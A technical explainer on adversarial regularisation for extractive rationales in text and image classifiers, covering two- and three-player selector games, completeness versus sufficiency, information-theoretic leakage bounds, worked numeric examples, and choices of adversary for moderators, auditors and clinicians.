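# Adversarial regularisation for explanations that cover all the relevant evidence

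## Why explanations that suffice for a prediction leave evidence out

Some text classifiers explain a decision by pointing to the words that support it, called the rationale. One network, the selector, picks these words from the input, and a second, the predictor, predicts the label from them alone. Adversarial regularisation trains the selector to include all the relevant evidence in the rationale, not just enough to predict the label. It adds a third network that predicts the label from the words left out, and it penalises the selector when that prediction succeeds.

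The method came partly from work on online abuse. In *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018) trained a model to find personal attacks in comments by Wikipedia editors. One comment in their test set is headed "idiotic sad case", contains several sexual insults, complains at length about deleted contributions, and near the end calls its target an "obtuse looser". Any one of these insults is enough to classify the comment as an attack. Classifiers do rely on a few words in this way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which scored each word's contribution to a toxicity classifier's output, shows a correctly classified comment in which a minority of the words drove the prediction.

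An explanation that marks only one insult is accurate but incomplete. A moderator who has to judge how serious the comment is sees only part of what is wrong with it. The effect is worse for the comment's author, who may reasonably conclude, if the platform removes the comment and highlights a single phrase as the reason, that the rest was acceptable. In fact, the other insults went unmarked only because one was enough to settle the classification. Comments with more than one attack are common, making up 29% of the attacking comments that Carton and colleagues had annotators mark up by hand.

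### The two-player scheme

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced the standard design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They wanted rationales without paying people to mark them, so their training data consist of texts and labels only. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. Sampling from those probabilities produces a mask, a list with a 1 for every selected word and a 0 for every other. The predictor receives only the selected words, which form the rationale. The other words can therefore affect the predictor's output only by influencing which words the selector picks.

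Both networks train on the same cost, which for one text and one sampled mask is

cost = (prediction − label)² + λ₁ × (number of selected words) + λ₂ × (number of transitions)

A transition is a place where the mask switches from 0 to 1 or back, so the last term discourages scattered single words and favours phrases. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much brevity and continuity count relative to accuracy. Because the mask contains only ones and zeros, ordinary gradient descent cannot train the selector through it. Lei and colleagues instead sample masks, compute the loss for each, and shift the selector's probabilities towards masks with lower loss. The predictor learns in the usual way from the rationales it receives. Researchers describe this arrangement as a two-player cooperative game because the selector and predictor benefit from the same improvements. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions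 via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still takes it as the starting point for classifiers of this kind.

Lei and colleagues tested the scheme on beer reviews in which each reviewer rates appearance, smell and other aspects separately. It worked well by the measure they chose, precision, which is the share of the selected words that belong in the rationale. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, 96% of the words it selected were in sentences about appearance. Precision does not measure how many relevant words the model left out.

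Three properties separate these questions. A rationale is *sufficient* if it predicts the label as well as the whole input does. It is *complete* if no relevant evidence remains in the complement, which is everything in the input that the selector left out. In the Wikipedia comment, the relevant evidence is every personal attack. A rationale is *compact* if it is short and made of few continuous pieces. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) turns all three into formal conditions and calls completeness "comprehensiveness". Its formal condition for comprehensiveness is weaker than the definition of completeness above, because it requires only that the label be harder to predict from the complement than from the rationale by some fixed margin.

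Lei and colleagues asked for rationales that are short and sufficient, and their training objective has a term for each of those aims but none for completeness. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* gives an example of the result. A reviewer dislikes the look of a beer, calling it cloudy, washed out, "pretty gross", and similar to swamp water, with no head and no lacing. The two-player model selected only "really cloudy lots", "yellow", and the word "no" twice, leaving "pretty gross" in the complement.

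This sort of omission happens because marking more words can add more to the penalty than it takes off the prediction error. Suppose the selector has already marked one insult, and a second insult, two words long, appears elsewhere in the comment. Marking it adds two words and two transitions. Carton and colleagues, who tuned a two-player model on the Wikipedia comments, settled on weights of 0.0006 per word and 0.0012 per transition, so marking the second insult adds a penalty of 0.0036. It can reduce the squared error by no more than the amount left, and 0.0036 is the square of 0.06. Once the prediction is within 0.06 of the label, marking the second insult raises the total loss even if it makes the prediction perfect.

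Real selectors do not follow this sum exactly. Carton and colleagues found that their two-player model marked more phrases than it needed, apparently as a hedge against uncertain predictions. But nothing in the training objective makes the selector keep the extra phrases as the predictor improves and its uncertainty falls.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

Later work usually replaces the squared error with a loss from information theory, which makes the argument about missing evidence clearer. A coin toss can introduce the concepts behind this loss.

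Someone flips a fair coin out of sight. The *entropy* of the outcome, the average uncertainty about it, is 1 bit. A witness then reports the result, and this witness is right nine times out of ten. Some uncertainty remains after the report:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The 0.47 bits of uncertainty that remain are the conditional entropy H(Y|Z), where Y is the outcome and Z is the report. The report has removed 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of uncertainty, which is the *mutual information* between report and outcome, I(Y;Z).

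*Cross-entropy* measures how well a forecaster uses the report. The penalty for giving probability q to what actually happened is −log₂ q bits, and the cross-entropy is the average penalty. If the witness is right 90% of the time, a forecaster who puts 90% on whatever the witness reported averages 0.47 bits. One who puts 99% on it averages 0.68, because the penalty is much larger when the witness is wrong, and one who ignores the witness and says 50% averages 1 bit. No forecaster can average less than the conditional entropy, so a low cross-entropy proves that the report was informative. A high one may only mean that the forecaster was poor.

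In a rationale model, the label corresponds to the coin, the rationale to the report, and the predictor to the forecaster. The data fix the label's entropy, so choosing the rationale that has the most mutual information with the label is the same as choosing the one that leaves the least conditional entropy. Training approximates this by minimising the predictor's cross-entropy.

### Diminishing returns

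Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking Free from MMI* that this criterion, maximum mutual information (MMI), causes selectors to miss evidence. Their example is a review containing the sentence "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half is enough to show that the review is positive. Once a selector has found one half, adding the other barely reduces the loss, so training does little to make the selector add it, and the other half tends to be left out.

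Liu and colleagues give two reasons for the small reward. One is that the predictor ends with a sigmoid function, which converts an unbounded score into a probability between 0 and 1. The curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so raising the score from 0 to 3 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, but raising it from 3 to 6 lifts the probability only to 0.998. The selector learns from the gradient, which is close to zero where the curve is flat.

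The second reason would hold even for a perfect predictor. If the full rationale consists of two parts, R₁ and R₂, then what R₂ adds once R₁ is known is

I(Y;R₂|R₁) = I(Y;R₁,R₂) − I(Y;R₁)

and this can be much less than I(Y;R₂), the information R₂ carries by itself. A second witness to the coin flip, as reliable as the first and independent of them, would provide 0.53 bits alone but adds only 0.21 after the first has spoken. The inequality is not a law, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Some pieces of evidence are worth more together than apart: "not" reveals little about a film until the reader also has the word "funny". Diminishing returns set in where pieces of evidence repeat one another, and a comment with five insults is a case of exactly that.

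Liu and colleagues tested whether the effect appears in practice by giving the predictor from an ordinary two-player model rationales that people had marked by hand. They replaced a growing share of the marked words with random words from the rest of the same text, so the length stayed constant while the share of true rationale ranged from 0% to 100%. On reviews of beer aroma, accuracy rose and cross-entropy fell as that share increased, but both changes slowed once it passed 60%. They ran the same test on three more sets of beer and hotel reviews. The experiment measures how the loss changes with the share of true rationale for a predictor that has finished training, and does not show that a selector would settle at 60%. The predictor had also been trained on its own selector's partial rationales, so it may have learned to predict without the rest of the evidence.

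The rationales that two-player models produce fit the account fairly well. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for the plain two-player model. Recall is the share of the hand-marked words that the selector found.

| Reviews | Words selected | Words marked by people | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 14.7% | 18.5% | 78.2% | 75.0% | 59.7% |
| Beer, aroma | 15.2% | 15.6% | 81.7% | 67.0% | 64.7% |
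| Hotel, service | 15.3% | 11.5% | 96.5% | 41.0% | 54.6% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 15.3% | 8.9% | 97.2% | 28.1% | 48.7% |

On hotel cleanliness, the predictor was right 97% of the time, but the selector missed half of what annotators had marked. The limit on length did not cause this, because the selector chose far more words than the annotators did. On beer appearance, the limit does explain part of what the selector missed, since a selection of 14.7% of the text cannot cover markings that average 18.5%.

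The hotel figures also show that an explanation can leave evidence out without being too short, so users can't judge from its length whether it is complete. Lei and colleagues penalised every selected word, so their selector can reduce the penalty by selecting fewer words. Liu and colleagues used a more recent penalty that pushes the selection towards a set length, here about 15% of the text, even if some of the selected words are irrelevant. Replacing an irrelevant word with a relevant one would make the explanation more complete, but it barely changes the loss, so the irrelevant word stays.

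Liu and colleagues propose training the selector without cross-entropy. They instead reward it for choosing words that produce a strong response inside the predictor's network, and they found that this response grew faster as true evidence accumulated. Recall rose on all four sets of reviews, by between 1.7 and 5.6 percentage points. This modest gain suggests that weak rewards for the last pieces of evidence are only part of the problem.

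Adversarial regularisation keeps the original loss and adds a penalty for evidence left in the complement. A second predictor, the adversary, learns to predict the label from the complement alone, and the selector is penalised when the adversary does well. Leaving out an insult therefore increases the selector's loss even if the insult did not help the predictor, because the adversary can use it to identify the comment as an attack. The penalty is meant to reduce leakage, the information about the label that remains in the complement, measured in bits. Carton and colleagues developed the idea independently of *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which named the joint training of selector, predictor and adversary a three-player game.

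### When a minimal explanation is the better goal

A complete explanation is the wrong choice for some purposes. Someone who asks whether a decision would stand if everything else in the input were different wants the smallest set of features that settles it. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train networks to output such sets, which they call sufficient reasons. A set is sufficient if the model's prediction stays the same when the chosen features are held fixed and the others change. The test may replace each remaining feature with a neutral value, draw replacements at random, or, in the strictest version, cover every possible value within some distance of the original. Bassan and colleagues recommend the strictest version for safety-critical systems, where a single counterexample may be crucial. Adding redundant evidence to a sufficient set would preserve the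 guarantee but make it harder to see which features it depends on.

An explanation's size matters because sufficiency alone is easy to satisfy. The entire input is always a sufficient reason for its own classification, as *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) observes, but it explains nothing. The same paper cites an old estimate from psychology that a person probably can't take in more than nine features. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites cognitive science research showing that people generally prefer short explanations.

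Even if people prefer short explanations, they may not be able to use them. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to guess whether 100 film reviews were positive or negative from fragments of each. The fragments ranged from 10% to 50% of the text, and at each length some workers saw a model's rationale while others saw randomly chosen words. At 10%, workers were no more accurate with the rationales (0.61) than with the random words (0.63). Accuracy with the rationales rose with length and began to level off at around 40% of the text, whereas most earlier studies had extracted only 10–30% from the same reviews. This result, from one dataset and one model, is evidence against making rationales as short as possible. It is weaker evidence for making them complete, because the workers needed only enough text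 to guess the label, and a reader can do that long before seeing every reason for it.

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) compared complete and minimal highlighting directly. They asked crowd workers to predict what share of people would find a comment toxic, choosing among four ranges. All the workers in this comparison saw the prediction of a classifier that was often wrong. Some also saw every passage that an adversarially trained selector had marked, and others saw only the single most toxic passage. Accuracy was 0.524 with complete highlighting and 0.526 with minimal highlighting. The study was poorly suited to finding a difference, because the classifier rated about half the comments non-toxic and so highlighted little or nothing in them under either condition. The workers also didn't have to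 apply a site's rules or justify the outcome to the person who wrote the comment, as a moderator does. Still, the result does not support the idea that complete highlighting makes people better judges of toxicity.

The same experiment showed a risk in any kind of highlighting. Workers who saw highlights without the classifier's prediction underestimated toxicity more often than workers who saw the plain text, with a false negative rate of 0.353 against 0.276. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked the rest. If they are right, a moderator is likely to miss an attack that the selector did not highlight, even when the full comment is on the screen.

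## Deciding which evidence the explanation must cover

A complete rationale leaves no relevant evidence in the complement. What counts as relevant depends partly on who or what examines the complement, because a network trained on thousands of complements may find a pattern in them that a person, or a classifier trained only on whole texts, would miss.

"All the relevant evidence" can mean at least four things:

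- what any classifier could use to predict the label
- what one given model uses
- what people would mark
- what causes the label

These can differ within a single input, and they call for different adversaries, so the choice has to come before training.

### An image made of two identical halves

Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, use an artificial example to distinguish the evidence one model uses from the evidence any model could use. Every image in the dataset consists of two identical copies of a smaller picture, side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy and another only the right, and they are equally accurate because the copies contain the same information. If a selector has to mark the pixels whose removal makes the left-hand classifier fail, it marks only the left copy and so misses half the evidence, because marking the right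 copy as well would make the rationale larger without making that classifier any worse.

This is the extreme case of diminishing returns. Once the left copy L is in the rationale, the right copy R adds no information about the label Y, so I(Y;R|L) = 0. But I(Y;R) is as large as I(Y;L,R), so the complement still holds all the information about the label that the whole image held, and leakage is at its maximum. If the adversary were the left-hand classifier with frozen weights, it would not detect this leakage, because the left copy would be blank and the classifier could only guess. A new network trained on the complements would learn to use the right copy and become as accurate as either original classifier.

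As a remedy, Żołna and colleagues propose a mask that must stop all plausible classifiers from classifying the image correctly. They consider every classifier that a given type of network could implement, and weight each one by how well it classifies the images after the marked pixels are removed. The selector's score is the weighted average over all of them. If the selector marks only the left copy, the classifier that uses the right copy still performs well, keeps a large weight and lowers the score, so the selector has to mark both copies. A penalty on the mask's size discourages it from marking the entire image. Nobody can compute an average over all possible networks, so in practice the method keeps training one classifier on masked images and reuses its earlier versions.

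Two equally good classifiers can rely on partly different features, though Żołna and colleagues think it unlikely that they would use entirely separate pixels in ordinary images. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) studied such differences in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets, including spoken letters and small photographs, and varied only the random choices made during training. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a small margin of the best, at most three percentage points. When two of these networks gave the same answer for the same input, they often appeared to rely on partly different features. On the three datasets that were not standard image benchmarks, the overlap in features was generally lowest when the networks had started from different random weights. Apicella and colleagues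 measured reliance with attribution methods, which score how much each feature contributes to an output, and they caution that a low overlap does not prove that two networks work differently inside.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary model among many equally good ones.

### Explaining one given model

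Sometimes the reader needs to understand that one model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know what the bank's model responded to, and learning what some other model might have used doesn't help.

Chen and colleagues tested this on data from a lending site, using two versions of Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among the input features. The first version credits only features that the model uses, while the second also credits features correlated with them. For each applicant, the researchers replaced up to ten of the highest-ranked features with average values and measured the change in the predicted risk of default. The risk fell much further when they used the first version's ranking. In a separate test, the second version credited body mass index even though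 the model used only age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict deaths.

A mask built against many classifiers can mislead in the same way. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained selectors against either one fixed classifier or a pool of continually trained ones. They warn that a mask built against the pool is meant to cover whatever any hypothetical classifier could use, so it may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. With the two-copy image, such a mask marks both copies, and an auditor examining the classifier that uses only the left copy would wrongly conclude that it also uses the right one.

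The adversary for this purpose should therefore be the model under examination, with its weights frozen. Further training would turn it into a different model. Phang and colleagues note that a classifier trained continually on masked images learns to use whatever evidence the mask leaves.

A selector may beat a frozen adversary by damaging the image without hiding the object in it, because neural networks can fail on small, unnatural changes. Żołna and colleagues found signs of this when they tested masks on 37 other classifiers. Most of these failed on images masked against a frozen classifier, but their accuracy rose dramatically once an algorithm had filled in the holes from the surrounding pixels, so the images still contained enough of the object to identify it. There was no similar rise when the masks came from training against a changing classifier. An auditor who uses a frozen model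 should run the same check before concluding that a mask shows what the model relies on.

The three-player game is a special case because its predictor reads only the rationale. The adversary can therefore reveal what another classifier could have used, but nothing more about what the predictor used. So a three-player system trained from scratch can show a moderator what is in a comment, but its rationales do not explain the decisions of a moderation model already in service.

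### Matching what people would mark

A classifier can also use words that no moderator would call an attack. If abusive comments often complain about deleted edits, for example, the word "deleting" helps to predict the label, and an adversary that finds it in the complement will push the selector to mark it. The labels may also be too coarse to teach a network what a platform counts as an attack. In one comment from the test set that Carton and colleagues used, the commenter accuses an editor of "dumb insolence" while imposing a three-hour block. Whether that phrase is a personal attack depends on the platform's rules.

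For this target, an adversary can help train the selector, but only a comparison with human annotations can show whether the rationale is complete. High scores from a model are a poor substitute. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They extracted rationales for its predictions with two methods, including MaRC, which comes from *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025). To measure comprehensiveness, they removed the rationale and recorded how far the frozen classifier's confidence fell, on a scale where 1 is the drop from removing the whole text. MaRC scored 0.78, and a random selection scored 0.45.

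A legal expert then read the rationales for ten cases. In seven, the expert judged that MaRC's selection neither supported the finding of a violation nor gave enough information to reach it. The other method, ISR, failed on both counts in nine cases. The study was small, and the expert's main complaint was that the rationales were snippets cut off mid-sentence, so some of the failures come from presentation rather than the choice of evidence. They did not come from selecting too little text. A second expert marked the same cases by hand and selected 3,959 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with MaRC's 5,183, yet the first expert found the second expert's selections far more sufficient.

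Even the automatic scores depended on the classifier used to evaluate the complement. When Namazov and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words and retrained the classifier on what was left, MaRC no longer scored highest. That test also made the rationales equal in length, so retraining may not explain the whole change.

### Finding what causes the label

In scientific work, a model may be only a means of learning about the world. Chen and colleagues give the example of searching for genes that determine whether a cancer responds to a drug. They used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients but simulated the drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, so they knew which genes mattered. Then they fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and drop the others. As with the two-copy image, a dropped gene may be as informative as the one that stays,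 and it may be the true cause. Spreading credit across correlated genes recovered more of the 40 than crediting only the genes in the model.

That makes it a good way to choose genes for further testing, as Chen and colleagues intended. It does not identify causes, because a gene that merely accompanies a cause also receives credit. Adversarial training has the same limitation. The adversary responds to anything that predicts the label, whether or not changing it would change the label. Distinguishing causes from other predictors takes experiments or assumptions about how the labels arose.

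Lack of access to the model can also restrict the choice of evidence. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) presents a system that estimates feature importance from the data and a model's predictions without querying the model, so the system can aim only for explanations that reflect the data.

The table sets out the four targets, with the two-copy image as an example.

| Evidence to cover | Adversary or check | Complete explanation of the two-copy image |
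|---|---|---|
| What any classifier could use | An adversary that keeps retraining on the complement | Both copies |
| What one given model uses | That model, frozen | Only the copy that the model reads |
| What people would mark | A retrained adversary during training, then recall against annotations | Whatever annotators mark, probably the object in both copies |
| What causes the label | Experiments or causal assumptions | Depends on the labelling: only the left copy if the labeller saw nothing else |

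### Evidence for and against a label

All four targets leave open how to handle an input that contains evidence on both sides. A review may praise a beer's colour and complain about its taste, and an ordinary rationale puts everything relevant into one selection. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead trains a system to produce a separate rationale for each possible label.

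Their game has three players for each label. For the label "positive", they are:

- a factual selector, which works on reviews that really are positive and marks the case for "positive"
- a counterfactual selector, which works on negative reviews and also marks the case for "positive"
- a discriminator, which sees only the marked words and estimates the probability that they came from the factual selector

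The discriminator is rewarded for telling the two sources apart. Both selectors are rewarded when it classifies their words as coming from a truly positive review, subject to limits on how much they select and how scattered the selections are. The factual selector's objective therefore aligns with the discriminator's, and the counterfactual selector works against them. Three more players do the same for "negative".

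In their main theoretical result, Chang and colleagues prove that the factual selector does best by marking words more common under its own label, and that the counterfactual selector does best by copying those choices as far as its own texts allow. Suppose "excellent" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. The factual selector can mark it in 30% of its positive reviews, but the counterfactual selector, which works on negative reviews, can mark it in only 5%. The discriminator therefore learns that "excellent" points to a truly positive review. Commas are about as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, so marking them gives the factual selector no such advantage. The proof ignores word order and assumes that, for a given label, words occur independently of one another, which is not true of real reviews, as the earlier example of "not" and "funny" shows.

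In tests on Amazon reviews with separate sections for pros and cons, the system found evidence against the true label that was mostly genuine but far from complete. On book reviews, 72% of the words it marked came from the right section, but they covered only 20% of that section. On electronics reviews, the figures were 76% and 14%. The recall figures somewhat understate how much evidence the system found, because the researchers counted up to 100 words after each heading as evidence, including filler. Still, the game has no adversary that examines the unselected words, so it doesn't reward a selector for finding every objection to a product.

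The system can also mark text as an objection when the reviewer has none to the aspect being judged. One reviewer liked a beer's appearance, and the system marked "two inches of frothy light brown head with excellent retention" as evidence for the label "positive". It also marked "really light body like water" as evidence against the appearance, but that phrase describes how the beer feels in the mouth.

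### Choosing for a moderator, an auditor and a clinician

A moderator needs to see every passage that breaks the platform's rules, so the explanation should cover the passages people would mark. When only comment-level labels are available, it is reasonable to train the selector against an adversary that keeps retraining. Completeness is measured by recall on comments that experienced moderators have marked up under those rules. Precision also matters, because the explanation should leave out words that predict abuse but aren't abusive.

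To find out what a deployed system relies on, a model auditor should freeze that system and use it as the adversary. If the auditor also wants to know whether the input contains other evidence that a replacement model could use, retraining can show this, and it helps to train several models and compare them. Apicella and colleagues recommend accompanying any averaged explanation with a measure of disagreement, such as how often each feature ranks among the most important, so that the average does not hide conflicts between models.

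Żołna and colleagues argue that an explanation for a clinician reading a scan must show every part of the image that could influence the diagnosis, including parts that a particular classifier ignores, which calls for a retrained adversary. Clinicians usually weigh several diagnoses, so the evidence should also be sorted by which diagnosis it supports. Tim Miller proposed this kind of support, which he called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system offers evidence for and against each hypothesis, need not recommend an answer, and lets the user decide which hypotheses to explore. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies this approach to skin cancer, with positive and negative evidence for each diagnosis. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), Yin, Miller and colleagues want to give the approach a formal basis in computational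 argumentation, partly so that users can contest the system's output.

There is some evidence that this helps. In experiments reported in *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), people who saw evidence for and against each hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the system than people who received a recommendation, although they were slightly more likely to underuse it. Evidence from hospitals is more limited. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it built a tool to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. The clinicians came to trust the tool once a simple graph let them check its predictions against their own assessments. But the trial covered nine infants, and the clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on further treatment, so it could not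 show whether the tool would have improved their decisions.

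## Building the adversary and writing the selector's loss

An adversary that keeps retraining has to learn alongside the selector, because every change in what the selector marks also changes the complements. A three-player system therefore trains its networks in turn. Let X be the input, Y its label, R the rationale and C the complement. Each round takes a batch of labelled texts through five steps:

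1. The selector reads X and gives every word a probability of selection, and the program draws a mask from these probabilities.
2. The mask splits the text. R keeps the marked words, C keeps the unmarked ones, and each has blanks where the other has words.
3. The predictor reads R, and a gradient step reduces its error in predicting Y.
4. The adversary reads C, and a gradient step reduces its error in predicting Y.
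5. The program freezes the predictor and the adversary, then updates the selector to reduce its own loss:

selector's loss = predictor's loss + λ × penalty on the complement + price of the selection

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the price covers selected words and transitions, as in the two-player scheme.

In steps 3 and 4 the program has to treat R and C as fixed data. If the adversary's gradient reached the selector in step 4, it would train the selector to leave more evidence in the complement, because that reduces the adversary's error. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes how to prevent this in code. The program first trains the classifier on a detached copy of the complement, which blocks the gradient. It then freezes the classifier, recomputes the complement without detaching it, and updates the selector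 through it. As in the two-player scheme, the program has to estimate the gradient through the mask.

Some systems change the steps. Żołna and colleagues, for example, have no predictor that reads the rationale, only a classifier that they update in alternation with the selector. For each selector update, the newest version of the classifier has a 50% chance of serving as the adversary, and the stored earlier versions share the other 50%. Half of the classifier's loss comes from masked images and half from whole ones. They conjecture that the whole images keep the classifier accurate at ordinary classification, while the masked ones train it to use evidence that the mask has missed.

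### What the adversary's loss measures

Suppose the adversary gives label y the probability q(y|c) after reading complement c, and let p(y|c) be the true probability of that label given that complement. The adversary's cross-entropy, L_c, is the average of −log₂ q(Y|C). For any single text,

−log₂ q(Y|C) = −log₂ p(Y|C) + log₂ [p(Y|C) / q(Y|C)]

and averaging over all texts gives

L_c = H(Y|C) + D

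The first term on the right is the conditional entropy of the label given the complement. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. D cannot be negative because the logarithm is concave, so the average of log₂(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, which is log₂ 1 = 0. D is zero only when q and p agree. An ideal adversary's loss therefore equals H(Y|C), and any real adversary's loss is at least that.

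*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu et al.) uses the same decomposition for the predictor. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) proves the matching result for networks that try to hide a sensitive attribute, such as a person's age, when they encode an image. For any fixed encoding, the best possible adversary outputs the true conditional probabilities of the attribute given that encoding.

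Leakage is I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C). Label frequencies give H(Y), but H(Y|C) is unknown, so the only figure available in practice replaces it with the adversary's loss:

measured leakage = H(Y) − L_c = true leakage − D

Measured leakage is thus a lower bound on true leakage, and D is the gap between them. For the bound to hold, leakage needs to be measured on texts the adversary has not trained on, because it can memorise the labels of its training texts and score below H(Y|C) on them.

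The gap can be large even when the adversary has found the evidence. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip and the complement contains one cue that points to the correct label 90% of the time, so the true leakage is 0.531 bits. The table shows four adversaries that all predict the label the cue points to and differ only in how much probability they give it.

| Probability placed on the cue's label | Accuracy | L_c (bits) | Measured leakage (bits) |
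|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 0.637 | 0.363 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.677 | 0.323 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The last adversary predicts correctly nine times out of ten, but its cross-entropy suggests that almost nothing has leaked, because the loss on each of its rare mistakes is nearly 10 bits.

The adversary's accuracy gives a better bound. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) starts from the data-processing inequality. Because an adversary's guess depends only on what the adversary reads, the guess cannot carry more information about a hidden attribute than that material does. For a binary attribute, the paper derives a minimum error rate from this. The error rate e must be high enough that a coin with bias e has entropy of at least H(Y|C). An observed error rate therefore gives a lower bound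 on leakage. If the label's two values are equally likely, an error rate of 10% proves that the complement holds at least 0.531 bits of information about the label, however poorly calibrated the adversary's probabilities are.

A low cross-entropy for the predictor, L_p, still proves that the rationale is informative, but a high L_c may only mean that the adversary is poor. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) also wanted to remove an unwanted variable from an encoding. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, they express the conditional entropy as the lowest loss that any adversary could reach. They point out that adversarial training gives no upper bound on the information left behind, and suggest that training the adversary for longer could bring its gradient closer to that of the best adversary. Their own method uses an upper bound, which requires a network that reconstructs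 the input from the encoding and the unwanted variable. But the bound includes a constant they don't calculate, so training can lower the bound without showing how many bits of information remain.

### A worked example with two cues

A small made-up example shows how the penalty changes the selector's choice. The label is again a fair coin flip, and each text contains two cues, such as two insults. Each cue matches the label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Marking a cue adds 0.3 to the selector's loss. All the networks are ideal, so every prediction loss equals the matching entropy.

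One cue reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.469, as before. When a reader has both, they agree in 82% of texts (0.9² + 0.1²), and the label they agree on is right 98.8% of the time, which leaves 0.095 bits. In the other 18% they cancel out and leave the full bit. The average is

0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 ≈ 0.258 bits

The first cue therefore supplies 0.531 bits and the second adds 0.211. With λ = 1 and leakage as the penalty, the losses are:

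| Cues marked | Predictor's loss | Price | Two-player loss | Leakage | Three-player loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.742 | 1.742 |
| One | 0.469 | 0.3 | **0.769** | 0.531 | 1.300 |
| Both | 0.258 | 0.6 | 0.858 | 0 | **0.858** |

The two-player selector marks only one cue, because marking the second would add 0.3 to its loss and remove only 0.211. The three-player selector marks both. Leaving one cue in the complement gives the adversary 0.531 bits, far more than the 0.089 that leaving it there would otherwise take off the selector's loss. Any penalty weight λ above about 0.17 is enough to make the selector mark both cues.

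In the leakage column, marking the first cue removes only 0.211 bits from the complement, because the other cue still gives the adversary most of the pair's information. Marking the second removes another 0.531 bits. These returns increase by as much as the predictor's diminish, so at λ = 1 the two effects cancel and each cue is worth 0.742 bits, whichever is marked first. The three-player selector therefore marks both cues whenever the penalty per cue is below 0.742 bits, while the two-player selector does so only when it is below 0.211 bits.

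All this depends on how good the adversary is. With the overconfident adversary from the earlier table instead of the ideal one, measured leakage with one cue marked would be 0.002, the total loss would be 0.771, and the selector would again mark only one cue.

### Why a wrong adversary is not an uninformed one

The leakage penalty in the example is H(Y) − L_c, so it falls whenever the adversary's loss rises. An adversary with no evidence about a fair binary label assigns 50% to each label and has a loss of 1 bit. One that assigns 1% to the correct label has a loss of 6.6 bits. The penalty therefore rewards the selector more for misleading the adversary than for leaving it without evidence.

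A complement can mislead the adversary and still contain evidence. Suppose the adversary has learned to assign 90% probability to the label that a cue indicates. The selector receives the whole text and can often detect when the cue is wrong. If it marks the cue in texts where the cue is right and leaves it in the complement where the cue is wrong, the adversary's loss is 3.3 bits on each text where the cue remains. The selector's loss improves, but the unmarked cue now always indicates the opposite of the correct label. Once retrained, the adversary predicts the opposite of what the cue indicates and is right every time the cue appears. The selector must then change again, and the cycle can repeat.

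An ideal adversary would remove the incentive, since its loss can never exceed H(Y) and reaches that level only when the complement is uninformative. Real adversaries lag behind the selector, so the incentive remains. Roy and Boddeti make a related point about cross-entropy. In their example, an attribute has three possible values, and the first is correct. One adversary assigns them probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5, and another assigns 0.33 to each. A penalty based on cross-entropy rates the two adversaries equally because both give the correct value the same probability, but the first has partly ruled out the second value. Its output has an entropy of 1.46 bits, compared with 1.58 for the even split. They therefore train the encoder to raise the entropy of the adversary's output, regardless of which value is correct.

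### Three ways to write the penalty

The main adversarial methods for rationales and image masks each limit the reward for misleading the adversary, in different ways.

| Method | Penalty on the complement | When it is lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Carton and colleagues | [a(C) − a(blank)]² | The adversary answers as it would for a blank text |
| *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* | max{L_p − L_c + h, 0} | The adversary's loss exceeds the predictor's by at least h |
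| Żołna and colleagues | −(entropy of the adversary's output) | The adversary gives every label the same probability |

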